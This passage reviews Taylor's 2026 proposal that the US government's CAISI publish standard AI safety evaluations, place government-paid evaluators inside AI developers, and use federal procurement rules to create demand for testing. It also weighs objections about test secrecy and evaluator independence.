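Retests are quick only if a good test already exists and anyone competent can run it. Taylor (2026) argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that the US government should build and publish such tests. Taylor helped set up the federal AI safety effort at NIST in 2023 and now runs the company Axiomatic AI.

Taylor compares AI to chip manufacturing. Testing a silicon wafer only at the end of the line shows whether it failed, while measuring at every step shows which step went wrong in time to do something about it. He thinks frontier AI is mostly tested at the end, although developers release new systems about every six months.

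He therefore wants CAISI to publish standard evaluations alongside the classified ones, starting with biological defense, child safety and ways of tracing AI-generated material. More than 200 organizations joined NIST's consortium at its launch, and some of them already work on these subjects. Engineers inside the AI companies' teams would build the tests. Taylor says the government made a mistake in 2023 by not placing evaluators there, because his team had neither the money nor the access.

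Federal agencies could create demand for testing without a new AI law by refusing to buy a system unless the seller shows which limits it tested, how, and with what margin of uncertainty. Taylor cites as a precedent NIST's program for validating encryption products, which has run since 1995 and created a market for products that pass.

One objection to publishing a test is that it shows developers what to train for and attackers what to avoid. Taylor replies that the encryption methods protecting federal systems are also public, and that people trust them because experts everywhere have tried to break them. The comparison only partly works, because public encryption methods still rely on each user's secret key, and a fully public benchmark has no equivalent. CAISI could publish the method but keep the questions hidden, as NIST does with its face recognition photographs.

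Placing evaluators inside companies could also make them less independent. Taylor rejects a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a standards body that AI companies would fund, because it would put the measuring inside the institutions being measured. But the engineers Taylor proposes would also work inside those institutions every day. They would at least have a different employer if the government paid them, which is presumably why he asks Congress for the money. Placing three engineers at each of the five developers that have agreements with CAISI would take 15 people, nearly everyone its present budget seems able to pay for.
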